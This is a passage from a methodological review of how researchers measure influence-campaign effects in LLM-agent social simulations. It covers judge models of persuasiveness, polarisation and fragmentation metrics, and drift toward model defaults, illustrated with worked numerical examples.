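Suppose the scaling factor is 0.5, the persuasion weight is 0.15 and the author's stance is 0.8 (all invented). An agent at −0.4 would move 0.5 × 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.09 towards the author, and an agent at 0.6 would move 0.015. In IO Factory, the two agents would move equally far if their other values were the same, because its update rule doesn't include the agent's current score.

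PersuaRealSim's update rule tends to produce rapid early change followed by convergence, whatever the posts argue. Every post pulls its readers towards the author's stance, and the pull weakens as their stances get closer to it. If an agent closes 5% of the gap to a fixed stance in each step, 60% of the gap remains after 10 steps and 8% after 50. Burmester found this pattern and interpreted it as consistent with people becoming more alike through influence.

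The differences between writing styles are more informative because they depend on the judge. Burmester placed 20 campaign accounts among 80 audience agents in 200-step simulations about vaccination or climate policy. Campaign accounts that imitated scientific authority caused the largest and fastest shifts. Accounts that used emotional language did worse than the ordinary agents that replaced them in control runs. Burmester cautions that the study had limited power to detect differences because it used only three random seeds per topic.

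The forum might also explain the weak result for emotional language. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used another model to classify replies from ChangeMyView and found that only 1.0% relied on emotion alone, compared with 40.9% on reasoning alone. A judge trained on this forum has few purely emotional appeals to learn from, all addressed to people who had asked for counterarguments. The replies it learned from also had a median length of 583 characters, while the simulated agents write short posts like those on Twitter.

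The deltas show that a change happened, but not how large it was. To set the scaling factor, Burmester selected 1,500 threads with exactly one delta and had a language model rate the poster's stance before and after. The factor is the average size of these rated changes divided by the average size of the changes that the judge implied. The human record therefore supports the judge's ranking of arguments, but the size of a stance shift still depends on a language model's ratings. Matching the averages also doesn't show that the judge is right about individual threads, because the factor would be the same if the judge got the size of every change right but the direction wrong.

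Most posts in a feed aren't replies to the agent that reads them, but the judge needs an opinion for the posts to challenge. As a further approximation, a language model writes an opinion that matches the agent's current stance. Its prompt doesn't include the agent's persona, so two agents with the same stance would respond to the same feed in much the same way, even if one is a retired nurse and the other a student who distrusts doctors.

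### How well judge models predict persuasion

A judge model may misidentify which side a post supports, or it may identify the side correctly but misjudge whether the post would persuade anyone. Nasim and Fay's comparison with assigned attitudes and the ratings by Probine and colleagues test only how well a judge identifies stance. IO Factory and PersuaRealSim also require the judge to assess persuasiveness.

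Chen and colleagues tested that judgment with 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models, playing the original poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view. The team used Cohen's kappa to measure how well these decisions agreed with the real outcomes, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since half the replies had earned a delta, the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

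The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with the human posters. Checking one judge model against another is therefore weak validation, because they may share errors. For example, they gave too much weight to credibility and too little to emotion. Purely emotional replies had persuaded 42% of posters, but the models predicted only 24%. Few replies relied on emotion alone, so this comparison uses a small sample.

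Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies as persuasive when prompted to play the poster, but about 20% of the same replies when prompted to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. A matched baseline can't correct for this kind of error in a simulation. If a judge rates every post as twice as persuasive as it should, the stance shift doubles in both the campaign run and the baseline, and so does the difference between them.

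The test was hard because the models had no information about the posters except their writing, and the same argument can persuade one person but not another. It also required a yes-or-no answer, whereas IO Factory's judge returns a score.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, reports a more favourable result. Its judge model scored the effect of each reply, and the scores matched the deltas well as measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The paper concludes that the judge "can reliably capture human judgments in persuasive dialogues".

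The two results may differ because the judges had different tasks. *Ψ-Bench* did not test the effect score on counselling conversations, because that dataset lacks the patients' follow-up reactions. This suggests that the judge could see the poster's reaction when it scored the debates. IO Factory's judge has to predict a concession from the argument alone, which is much harder than recognising that someone has just conceded a point.

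A high ROC-AUC also wouldn't show that the size of a lift is accurate, because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a judge halved all its persuasiveness scores, its ROC-AUC would stay the same, but every change in IO Factory would be half as large.

### Testing a written rule

| Approach | What sets the direction of a shift | What sets its size | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
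| Text scores in Probine and colleagues | Similarity of posts to two reference texts | The same similarities, on a scale that depends on the wording | 100 posts rated by authors of the study |
| IO Factory | The judge's reading of the post | The judge's readings and values set by the researchers | None reported for the judge |
| PersuaRealSim | The author's stance relative to the reader's | A trained judge and one scaling factor | Deltas for the judge's training; a language model's ratings for the scaling factor |

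A written rule has an advantage over a survey of agents because a reader can examine and reject each of its assumptions. IO Factory's rule, for instance, assumes that doubling an agent's trust in a source doubles the effect of that source's posts, and that the posts have no effect when trust is zero. It has no term for forgetting, so a change lasts until another post reverses it. Similar assumptions may affect a language model's answer to a survey question, but nobody can list them.

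Testing how much the result depends on the update rule's settings also takes little computation. Because IO Factory logs every exposure and judge reading, a researcher could recalculate the lift with the update rate halved or doubled, with no floor under the repetition weight, or with equal trust in all sources. The recalculation would be approximate, since the campaign manager might have given different instructions in response to different scores, but a few complete reruns could show how much this matters. To test the judge, the researcher could show people a sample of the simulation's posts, including some from the baseline, and compare their change in opinion with the change that the rule predicts.

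## Network fragmentation and polarisation

The average stance shift can be zero even when a campaign divides its audience, for example if half the agents move one point towards the campaign's goal and the other half move one point away. Many papers therefore also report "polarisation", but they use the word both for fragmentation, which is how little the network's communities interact, and for dispersion, which is how far apart the agents' opinions are. Either can rise without the other, because agents who disagree may still interact often, and communities that never interact may hold the same views.

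### Measuring how far opinions spread

The usual measure of dispersion is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion:

dispersion = (1/*n*) Σ (*o*ᵢ − *ō*)²

Here *o*ᵢ is an agent's opinion from −1 to 1, *ō* is the mean and *n* is the number of agents. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, call this quantity polarisation. They also report "extremization", the average of |*o*ᵢ|, which is high whenever agents hold strong views, even if they all agree.

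In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) define "stance polarization" as the absolute difference between the share of posts in favour of a position and the share against it. The table compares the three measures for the case where every agent posts equally often and takes a side.

| Opinions in the audience | Variance | Extremization | Gap between shares |
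|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% at −1, 95% at 1 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Half at −0.5, half at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everyone at 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

If a campaign won over nearly all of an evenly split audience, the variance would fall and the gap would rise, so two papers could report opposite effects on "polarisation" from the same run. Variance also doesn't show whether opinions form camps. It is 0.33 both for an audience spread evenly from −1 to 1 and for one split equally between −0.58 and 0.58.

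### Measuring camps

Measures of fragmentation start from a list of ties or interactions and a group label for each agent, such as its side in the debate. The same-group edge ratio, *W*, is the simplest:

*W* = interactions within groups / all interactions.

Some of these interactions would occur even if agents ignored the labels. The expected share, *E*, depends on how active each group is. For each group, multiply the share of interactions that start in it by the share that end in it, and then add up the results. Modularity and assortativity both compare *W* with *E*:

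modularity = *W* − *E*

assortativity = (*W* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

If two groups are equally large and active, the share of ties expected inside groups under random mixing is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the actual share is 70%, modularity is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and assortativity is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If one group instead has 90% of the agents and everyone mixes at random, the expected share is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

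| Network | Same-group edge ratio | Modularity | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, 70% of ties inside them | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 90/10 split, random mixing | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the edge ratio alone, the second network looks more divided, although its agents pay no attention to group.

Researchers often use an algorithm to find the groups that give the highest modularity. The algorithm finds groups even in a random network, and these groups may be unrelated to stance. In one of Gu and colleagues' simulations, modularity was 0.560 while assortativity was −0.272. The two measures always have the same sign when calculated for the same groups, so these values must describe different groupings.

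### Campaign accounts in the network

Campaign accounts can raise all three fragmentation measures even when the audience's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose audience agents have 1,000 interactions with one another, spread evenly within and between two equal camps. The edge ratio is 0.5, and modularity and assortativity are both 0. If campaign accounts assigned to the first camp add 500 interactions, all with one another, 1,000 of the 1,500 interactions are within camps. The edge ratio rises to 0.67, modularity to 0.11 and assortativity to 0.25. If the researcher instead labels the campaign accounts as a third group, assortativity rises to 0.5.

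The example is realistic because the campaign accounts in the hashtag experiment by Orlando and colleagues mostly re-shared one another's posts. To measure a campaign's effect on the audience, researchers should remove campaign accounts and their ties before calculating dispersion or any of these measures.

### Echo chambers without persuasion

Camps can also form among audience agents whose stances never change. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100 agents a short biography and a fixed stance on the regulation of advanced AI, and ran no campaign. Each agent had a 30% chance of becoming active in each of 15 rounds. An active agent saw recent posts from its direct neighbours, five by default, and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The team built a network from the reposts and replies and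 measured its assortativity and same-group edge ratio. The main results come from GPT-5.2, with 30 runs per condition.

The team varied the starting network's homophily, the tendency of ties to connect agents with similar stances, without changing how many ties each agent had. They also varied the feed size and which agents occupied the hubs, the positions with the most ties.

| Condition | Assortativity | Same-group edge ratio |
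|---|---|---|
| Low starting homophily (0.02–0.10) | 0.142 | 0.462 |
| Medium starting homophily (0.12–0.20), five posts in the feed | 0.247 | 0.542 |
| High starting homophily (0.22–0.30) | 0.287 | 0.538 |
| Medium starting homophily, ten posts in the feed | 0.277 | 0.568 |
| Agents against regulation as hubs | No significant difference between hub conditions | 0.690 |
| Agents for regulation as hubs | No significant difference between hub conditions | 0.759 |

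Assortativity was positive at every level of homophily, so agents interacted with their own stance group more than expected by chance. Persuasion cannot explain this pattern, because the agents' stances were fixed. A campaign study that reports only network fragmentation therefore provides no evidence that the campaign changed anyone's view.

The rise in the edge ratio from 0.462 to 0.542 may not show the shift that Ye and colleagues describe, from mostly cross-group contact to interaction like that in an echo chamber. A ratio of 0.5 is the chance level only for two equal groups, and their assortativity measure uses three (against regulation, neutral and for regulation). If the edge ratio uses the same three groups, the reported figures imply a chance level of about 0.35 to 0.39. Within-group contact would then already be above chance at 0.462, and crossing 0.5 would have no special meaning.

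The starting network may explain most of the division into camps. Agents saw only their neighbours' posts, so those whose neighbours mostly shared their stance would have interacted more with their own side even if they had replied at random. From the low to the high condition, the midpoint of starting homophily rose by 0.20 and final assortativity rose by 0.145. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because homophily uses the five-point stance scale and assortativity uses three groups, but they provide no evidence that the agents amplified the division. A control in which agents repost and reply at random would show how much the agents' own preferences add to it.

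Hub assignment changed the edge ratio but had no significant effect on assortativity. This is probably because hubs take part in many interactions, so assigning them to one group raises the expected share of within-group contact, much as a 90/10 split does. The edge ratio includes this increase, while assortativity corrects for it. A campaign that took over the hubs could therefore appear to fragment the network when measured by the edge ratio but not when measured by assortativity.

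The hub conditions had the same number of ties per agent and the same medium homophily as the network with an edge ratio of 0.542, and one of them assigned hubs at random, yet their lowest edge ratio was 0.690. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is about twice the difference between the two hub conditions in the table.

Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised both measures, perhaps because agents could more easily find a post they agreed with. If one post in ten matches an agent's view, the agent has a 41% chance of seeing at least one match in five posts and a 65% chance in ten. The evidence is weaker for the feed effect than for homophily. The feed effect's p-values, 0.014 for assortativity and 0.003 for the edge ratio, are not corrected for multiple comparisons. The five design choices give 24 pairwise comparisons across the two measures, so a strict correction would require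 p below about 0.002. Changing how often agents were active or how many rounds they remembered had no significant effect.

### A campaign to push both sides apart

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (June 2026) study dispersion. Their agents discuss a topic on a fixed network, either taken from Twitter or Reddit or generated artificially. At each step, one agent writes a post, and the model gives each recipient a new opinion based on the post and the recipient's previous opinion and stubbornness. Most experiments use GPT-4.1-mini. Results are averages over 10 runs, and the baseline is the same network without manipulation.

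The campaign consists of 2, 4 or 6 manipulators. The software moves each one from its starting opinion to the extreme on the same side (−1 or 1) and makes it more active and more stubborn. "Persistent" manipulators never change their opinion afterwards, while "susceptible" ones can. The paper gives only one prompt for writing posts, so manipulators seem to write like any other agent with an extreme view.

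More manipulators produced faster and larger increases in polarisation. Persistent manipulators had much more effect than susceptible ones, whose influence often faded as they moved back towards the others. Spreading manipulators across communities on both sides of the debate worked better than any other way of choosing them, including picking the agents with the most outgoing ties. These patterns were broadly similar on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, but the paper shows the sizes of the effects only in plots.

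The formula for polarisation covers all agents, including the manipulators. Suppose 94 ordinary agents have opinions centred on zero with a variance of 0.04, and six manipulators hold extreme opinions, three at −1 and three at +1. The variance of the whole network is then 0.94 × 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.098, more than double that of the ordinary agents, before any agent has posted. In a network of 1,000 agents, the same six would add only about 0.006. The text doesn't state the size of the networks, so it is unclear how much of the reported effect comes from counting the manipulators.

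The same formula affects the study's main conclusion about defences, that they reduce polarisation but generally don't restore the baseline. Persistent manipulators stay at −1 or 1 and remain in the calculation, so even if a defence returned every ordinary agent to its baseline opinion, the variance in the example would be 0.098, not 0.04. Measuring polarisation among ordinary agents alone would show whether the defences failed to restore the baseline.

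Some defences add moderators, whose own opinions are included in the polarisation score. Neutral moderators stay at 0, while contrarian moderators take the extreme position opposite to their neighbours' prevailing view. Without manipulators, contrarians could increase polarisation, though some of that increase may have come from their own opinions. In highly polarised settings with manipulators, contrarians generally reduced polarisation more than neutral moderators did. This finding is more convincing than the increase because the contrarians' own extreme opinions tend to raise the score.

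Making all agents more active also had a notable effect, probably because it diluted the manipulators' posts. If 94 ordinary agents have an average activity of 0.1 and six manipulators have an activity of 1, the manipulators write 39% of all posts. Doubling the ordinary agents' activity reduces this to 24%.

### Division as a side effect in IO Factory

Olejnik and colleagues calculate dispersion over audience agents only, which avoids counting the campaign's own accounts. They also report follow-edge similarity, the average similarity in stance score between audience agents connected by a follow. The table gives means over 13 matched pairs of runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

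| Measure | Campaign goal | Baseline | With campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | More trust in Russia, more support for eating insects | 1.906 (0.013) | 2.001 (0.026) |
| Dispersion | Less trust in public institutions | 3.865 (0.036) | 4.714 (0.349) |
| Follow-edge similarity | More trust in Russia, more support for eating insects | 0.843 (0.001) | 0.839 (0.001) |
| Follow-edge similarity | Less trust in public institutions | 0.776 (0.002) | 0.750 (0.010) |

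Dispersion was 5% higher with the first campaign and 22% higher with the second. Each campaign tried to move the audience in one direction rather than divide it, but opinions spread out because some agents moved further than others.

The increase in dispersion for public institutions suggests that the extra fall in trust was uneven across agents. If every agent's trust had fallen by an extra 0.336 points, the average lift, dispersion would not have changed. If the dispersion figure is a variance, and agents moved regardless of their starting scores, an extra fall of 2.9 points in about 12% of agents would explain both the lift and the added dispersion. The same figures could arise if trust fell further among agents that already distrusted institutions. This calculation is rough because the paper gives no formula for its dispersion measure.

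The small drop in follow-edge similarity doesn't show whether camps formed, because when opinions spread out, any two agents tend to become less similar, whether or not one follows the other. Researchers would need to compare connected agents with random pairs. If random pairs diverged much more than connected agents, the audience would have sorted itself into camps even though follow-edge similarity fell.

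### Agents that choose their ties

Agents cannot unfollow each other in the experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues. Gu and colleagues let agents change their connections and compared the resulting networks with real ones. They started from about 1,000 active users in each of three datasets: tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, tweets about the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. At each of 2,000 steps, a random agent read a limited feed and wrote a post. With a set probability, called the rewiring rate, it then dropped one connection and chose a new one. In the simplest version, it chose from five random candidates. Because agents replaced every connection they dropped, the total number of connections stayed the same.

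The team ran five language models five times each, alongside a traditional equation-based model and a version with random changes. The table shows the mean absolute error against the observed networks, with the range across language models.

| Dataset | Measure | Language models | Equations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Modularity | 0.026–0.029 | 0.064 | 0.116 |
| COVID-19 | Assortativity | 0.029–0.033 | 0.070 | 0.106 |
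| Ukraine | Modularity | 0.019–0.023 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Ukraine | Assortativity | 0.077–0.084 | 0.091 | 0.191 |
| Bluesky | Modularity | 0.016–0.024 | 0.026 | 0.056 |
| Bluesky | Assortativity | 0.006–0.013 | 0.002 | 0.101 |

The language models came closer than the equations to the observed networks in every row except assortativity on Bluesky. This is a good fit to the overall structure, but weaker evidence that the agents choose ties as people do. The team chose the rewiring rates by comparing simulations with the observed networks, and the best rates were 0.03 for Bluesky, 0.2 for COVID-19 and 0.5 for Ukraine. If the table uses these rates, its errors measure how well the simulator can fit known data, and the simulator might predict a new network less well. At a rate of 0.03, only about 60 ties change in 2,000 steps, so the Bluesky simulation could stay close to the real network mainly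 because so few ties change. A comparison with the unchanged starting network would have tested this.

The agents' individual choices are less reassuring. Given the same rewiring prompts, any two of the five models chose the same connection to drop and the same one to add only about 30% of the time. Yet their modularity errors were very similar, so many different sets of choices can lead to a similar overall result. Among real users who changed their stance, the simulations predicted the stance correctly 34% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for the random version.

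In the COVID-19 simulation with GPT-4o mini, the main communities drifted closer together, while the real ones stayed clearly apart. A campaign that kept two camps separate could look effective against this simulated baseline, even though the real camps stayed apart without it.

Final modularity on the COVID-19 data depended on the rule for suggesting new connections, ranging from 0.679 when the software suggested the most distant users in the network to 0.745 when it suggested users with the most similar posts. Exposing agents to negative news about vaccines lowered modularity by only 0.0055. The news also raised average support for vaccination, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the pro-vaccine majority responding with more supportive posts. A campaign against vaccines would therefore have failed to reduce support for vaccination in that run, even though it had changed the network.

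### When division counts as success

Greater dispersion is a success for manipulators who want to drive two sides apart, as in the study by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues. For a campaign that wants everyone to adopt one view, it can indicate either early progress or failure. Suppose all agents start at 0, and the campaign moves a share *f* of them to 1. The variance is *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.09 when the campaign has convinced 10% of the agents, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. Directional lift distinguishes the campaign that has barely started from the one that has almost won, although their variance is the same.

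A campaign meant to isolate a group succeeds if audience agents cut more ties across camps than in the matched baseline. The same fragmentation may hinder a campaign meant to spread a message widely, because fewer agents outside the camp will see the message. Researchers should state the campaign's intended outcome before the run begins, since almost any change in the network could otherwise pass for success.

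## Stance movement that occurs without a campaign

A campaign's goal can be met without the campaign, as when Bradley lost his lead in the Storhampton control run. Comparing stances before and after a campaign therefore measures the campaign's effect plus any change that would have happened anyway.

Audience agents drift when their stances move because the model pulls them towards the view it usually expresses, tends to agree with any statement, or answers differently when asked again. Nasim and Fay use "drift" more broadly, for all movement in a run without a campaign, including movement caused by agents influencing one another. Drift in this broader sense varied substantially across their eight claims, and for some it accounted for a sizeable part of the apparent campaign effect. A baseline for one topic therefore can't be used for another. Populations without a campaign also consistently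 lost diversity of opinion, so a fall in dispersion should be compared with a baseline, just as a change in the average should.

### The pull of the model's own view

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had Republican and Democrat agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent had only the instruction "You are an American", so its answers indicated the model's default view. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The team kept these ratings out of the conversation and ran each experiment 40 times with different personas.

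The default agent held its position while the partisan agents moved towards it, and they moved the same way in debates without the default agent. Republican agents who talked only to other Republicans also became more moderate, although research on echo chambers suggests that like-minded people make one another more extreme.

The main results came from GPT-3.5. To test what made the agents' stances move, Taubenfeld and colleagues further trained another model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers by an agent with a partisan persona. The debating agents then shifted towards that persona's view, although their own personas had stayed the same. This is good evidence that the movement comes from the model.

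Probine and colleagues estimated how strong the pull is in their networks of 30 agents. The rule they fitted to the agents' scored posts was, in its simplest form,

next stance = *s* × current stance + *n* × neighbours' average stance + *i* × initial stance + *p* × default stance.

The four weights add up to 1. For Llama 3.1 on climate change, *s* was 0.653, *n* was 0.018, *i* was 0.020 and *p* was 0.309, with a default stance of 0.675 on the scale from −1 to 1. Suppose every agent starts at −0.5, so that sceptics hear only from sceptics. Under the fitted rule, they would all be at −0.14 after one step and 0.11 after two, accepting the claim without having heard from a supporter, and would settle at about 0.60.

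Adding the default stance to the rule reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. The relative weights of neighbours and the default stance depend on the model and the topic. For Gemma 3 on gun control, they were almost equal, with *n* at 0.165 for neighbours and *p* at 0.172 for the default. Probine and colleagues caution that the default term may include effects of the prompt and of their stance measure.

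### Separating interaction from bias

Two agents that end up agreeing may have persuaded each other, or both may have moved towards the same default. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, built a statistical model to separate these explanations. They ran five-round dialogues between two agents on 12 statements, ranging from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent started with an assigned opinion from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and the researchers ran every combination of starting opinions 25 times. After each round, they asked both agents about the statement and its negation, and kept the answers out of the agents' memory.

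The model predicts how far an agent's opinion moves in a round:

expected shift = *a* × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + *b* × (default − own opinion) + *c* × (2 − own opinion) + *d* × (first speaker's initial opinion − own opinion).

The strength *a* measures interaction, *b* measures the pull of the default, *c* measures the tendency to agree, and *d* measures anchoring on the opening speaker. Only the agent that speaks second is subject to *d*. Each strength fades over the rounds at its own rate.

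Suppose the agent that opens the dialogue is at −1, its partner is at 1 and the default is 1.5. With invented strengths of 0.1 for *a*, 0.2 for *b* and 0.05 for *c*, the agent moves up by 0.2 because of its partner, 0.5 because of the default and 0.15 because it tends to agree. Its opinion rises by 0.85 in total, and less than a quarter of that is due to the partner.

The three influences all push this agent upwards, so one dialogue could not separate them. Brockers and colleagues separated them by varying the starting opinions and the wording. If an agent at −1 moves equally far whether its partner is at −2 or 2, the partner isn't the cause. Negating the statement reverses the default, but the tendency to agree still pushes the agent upwards.

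Across the six language models, the pull of the default explained more of the movement than any other single factor, and interaction came second for most models. In the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, interaction tended to be stronger than the default. Its share was larger partly because the biases in these models were small, and they also moved least overall. The tendency to agree was about as strong as the other two influences in Llama 3.1, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and negative in Qwen2.5. Anchoring predicted very little. Most of the movement happened in the first round or two, so taking the "before" reading after a short warm-up would leave out much of the drift.

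### Debates with and without peers

A more direct way to measure peer influence is to remove the peers, as Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) did in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* with six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude-Haiku-5.5. In each debate, six agents with Korean personas, three on each side, argued over a policy question, such as whether environmental protection or economic growth should come first. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds and could read everything the others had said. Before the debate and after each round, the researchers privately asked each agent which of two positions it was closer to.

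Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides, and on six of seven questions the even split turned into a clear majority. The transcripts looked like real deliberation, with agents responding to one another and giving reasons for both sides. The team then used three controls to find out where the movement came from:

- In the re-ask control, agents answered the same question three more times without any discussion. Their prompts contained nothing new, so a changed answer could only come from instability in the model's answers.
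- In the no-peer control, which the paper calls a sealed monologue, each agent spoke in all three rounds but saw only its own earlier turns. Any additional movement compared with the re-ask control must come from the agent's own writing.
- In the restatement control, the debate went ahead as usual, but the first-round prompt had one extra line naming the side the agent was on. Peers could still influence the agent, so a drop in movement shows how much depended on leaving the starting position out of the prompt.

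Even at temperature zero, re-asking changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers, and between 5% and 30% across the six models. The rooms stayed close to an even split because changes in the two directions largely cancelled out. On housing policy, 98% of GPT-6-sol's personas chose the same side, so the three seats for the other side went to rare dissenters. If the dissenters' first answers had been flukes, re-asking would have moved the rooms towards the majority, so that explanation is less likely.

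Removing the peers from a debate made little difference to its result. Agents changed sides in 41% to 50% of debate seats, depending on the model, and in 39% to 44% of monologue seats. In five of the six models, the average final number of agents on each side differed by less than half an agent between debates and monologues.

Similar averages don't rule out peer influence. In a room split three to three, peers pull in both directions, so they could change many agents' answers without changing the final count. Jang and colleagues therefore also compared individual answers. With GPT-6-sol, peers had a real but small effect. An agent's final answer differed between debate and monologue 4.6 percentage points more often than between two monologue runs.

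A ceiling may have hidden some of that effect. On five of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended within half an agent of unanimity in both conditions, so peers could add little. The clearest difference was on the one question that divided the personas, whether to rely on penalties or voluntary efforts to protect the environment. Debates on that question ended with an average of 2.50 agents in favour of penalties, compared with 1.95 for monologues.

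Rooms that started unanimous give stronger evidence of drift. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended with similar stances whether the agents all started on one side, all started on the other, or were split evenly. In the most extreme case, all six GPT-6-luna agents in a room started out favouring a better curriculum over more childcare support and ended up favouring childcare support.

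These results show that drift persists in 2026 models, but agents don't always drift toward the view the model expresses without a persona. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol almost always prioritized switching to renewable energy over adapting to climate change. With personas, 97% of agents preferred adaptation, and debates ended with an average of 5.95 out of six agents on that side. Using the model's own view to predict drift would have given the wrong direction. Running the actual personas without a campaign is a safer way to estimate drift.

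### Why one line can hold an agent in place

The restatement control had a much larger effect than removing the peers. The table shows the percentage of agents that changed sides when their starting position was their own survey answer. For the last column, Jang and colleagues repeated the survey in the restated rooms but removed each agent's own turns from the transcript in its prompt.

| Model | Nothing restated | Position restated | Restated, own turns removed |
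|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-6-luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

The extra line appeared only in the first-round prompt. An agent that read it argued for its side, and this argument stayed in the transcript for later rounds. Removing the agent's own turns from the survey prompt brought back much of the movement. In a separate run with GPT-6-sol, hiding a like-minded peer's turns had no such effect. The agent's own earlier text therefore kept its answer stable.

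Jang and colleagues don't determine why restating a position suppresses drift. The model may be keeping its character consistent, or it may treat the restated position as an instruction. In either case, a baseline that restates positions isn't neutral, because the restatement could also suppress a campaign's effect. The campaign run and its baseline must therefore both restate positions or both leave them out.

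Some simulations repeatedly remind agents of their positions. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025), every prompt gives the agent's previous yes-or-no answer and the percentage of peers who disagree. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini did so when a minority disagreed. These thresholds would probably be lower without the reminder of the previous answer. They also differed between changes from yes to no and changes from no to yes, as they would if the model had a default view or a tendency to agree. A campaign tested in only one direction could therefore look unusually strong or weak.

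### A four-arm example

Suppose a campaign tries to convince audience agents that Bill would be a good mayor. Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.40 in four sets of runs with the same audience. All the figures are invented.

| Arm | What agents have in their prompts | Final agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ask only | Persona and question | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| No-peer control | The above and their own posts | 0.50 | +0.10 |
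| Matched baseline | The above and other audience agents' posts | 0.53 | +0.13 |
| Campaign | The above and campaign posts | 0.60 | +0.20 |

Each arm adds one ingredient to the arm above it, so subtracting neighbouring arms shows what that ingredient contributed.

| Subtraction | Result | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign − matched baseline | 0.07 | The campaign, including its spread through audience agents |
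| Matched baseline − no-peer control | 0.03 | Audience agents influencing one another |
| No-peer control − re-ask only | 0.08 | The effect of agents' own writing |
| Re-ask only − no change | 0.02 | A lean in repeated answers |

The before-and-after difference is 0.20, almost three times the campaign's contribution of 0.07. Drift accounts for 0.10 of that difference, which is the whole change in the no-peer control.

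Measuring a campaign effect requires only the first subtraction. The other arms are used to explain the baseline, which matters when researchers claim that their agents persuaded one another. Without the no-peer control, they might attribute the baseline's whole rise of 0.13 to conversation, which contributed only 0.03.

The re-ask arm is also useful when a study counts how many agents changed their minds. If eight agents in 100 switch to Bill when asked again and eight switch away from him, average support stays the same, but 16% of agents have changed their answers. A report that a campaign "changed the minds of 20% of the audience" would then be weak evidence that the campaign had an effect.

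A fifth arm, where agents see their own posts and the campaign's posts but not one another's, could separate direct persuasion from spread. If agreement ends at 0.55, the campaign's direct effect is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. The remaining 0.02 of the campaign effect depends on peers, who may pass the message on or make it more convincing.

### When belief falls with and without the campaign

A campaign can have a positive effect even if agreement with its message falls. In the Murcia experiment by Buitrago López and colleagues, for example, the small Narrative Release campaigns mostly slowed a fall in agreement.

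Suppose agreement starts at 0.60 and drops to 0.45 in the baseline but only to 0.52 with the campaign. Directional lift, the measure that Olejnik and colleagues use, is the campaign change minus the baseline change, or −0.08 − (−0.15) = +0.07. The campaign prevented almost half of the fall, although the before-and-after difference of −0.08 would by itself suggest that it backfired. It would still be wrong to report that the campaign increased belief, because average agreement fell.

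The lift doesn't show that the campaign's arguments slowed the fall. If the fall came from audience agents reading one another's sceptical posts, any extra posts that pushed those out of the feed could have slowed it, even posts on an unrelated topic such as gardening.

### Where subtraction fails

Subtracting the baseline works only if a campaign adds the same amount at every baseline, which can't be true near the end of the scale. If drift alone raises agreement from 0.70 to 0.95, even the most persuasive campaign can add only 0.05, while a campaign for the opposite view can lower agreement by up to 0.95. Comparing the two lifts could therefore make the second campaign look better even if its messages were worse.

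The timing of the measurement matters for a similar reason. Suppose agents start 0.5 below the model's default and close 20% of the remaining gap in each step. A campaign that supports the default raises this to 30%. Its lift is 0.08 after three steps, 0.04 after ten and less than 0.01 after 20, because agents in the baseline also approach the default. A researcher who measures only at the end would conclude that the campaign did almost nothing. Plotting both arms over time avoids this mistake. Nasim and Fay also add rounds without campaign messages after the campaign to see whether a gain lasts.

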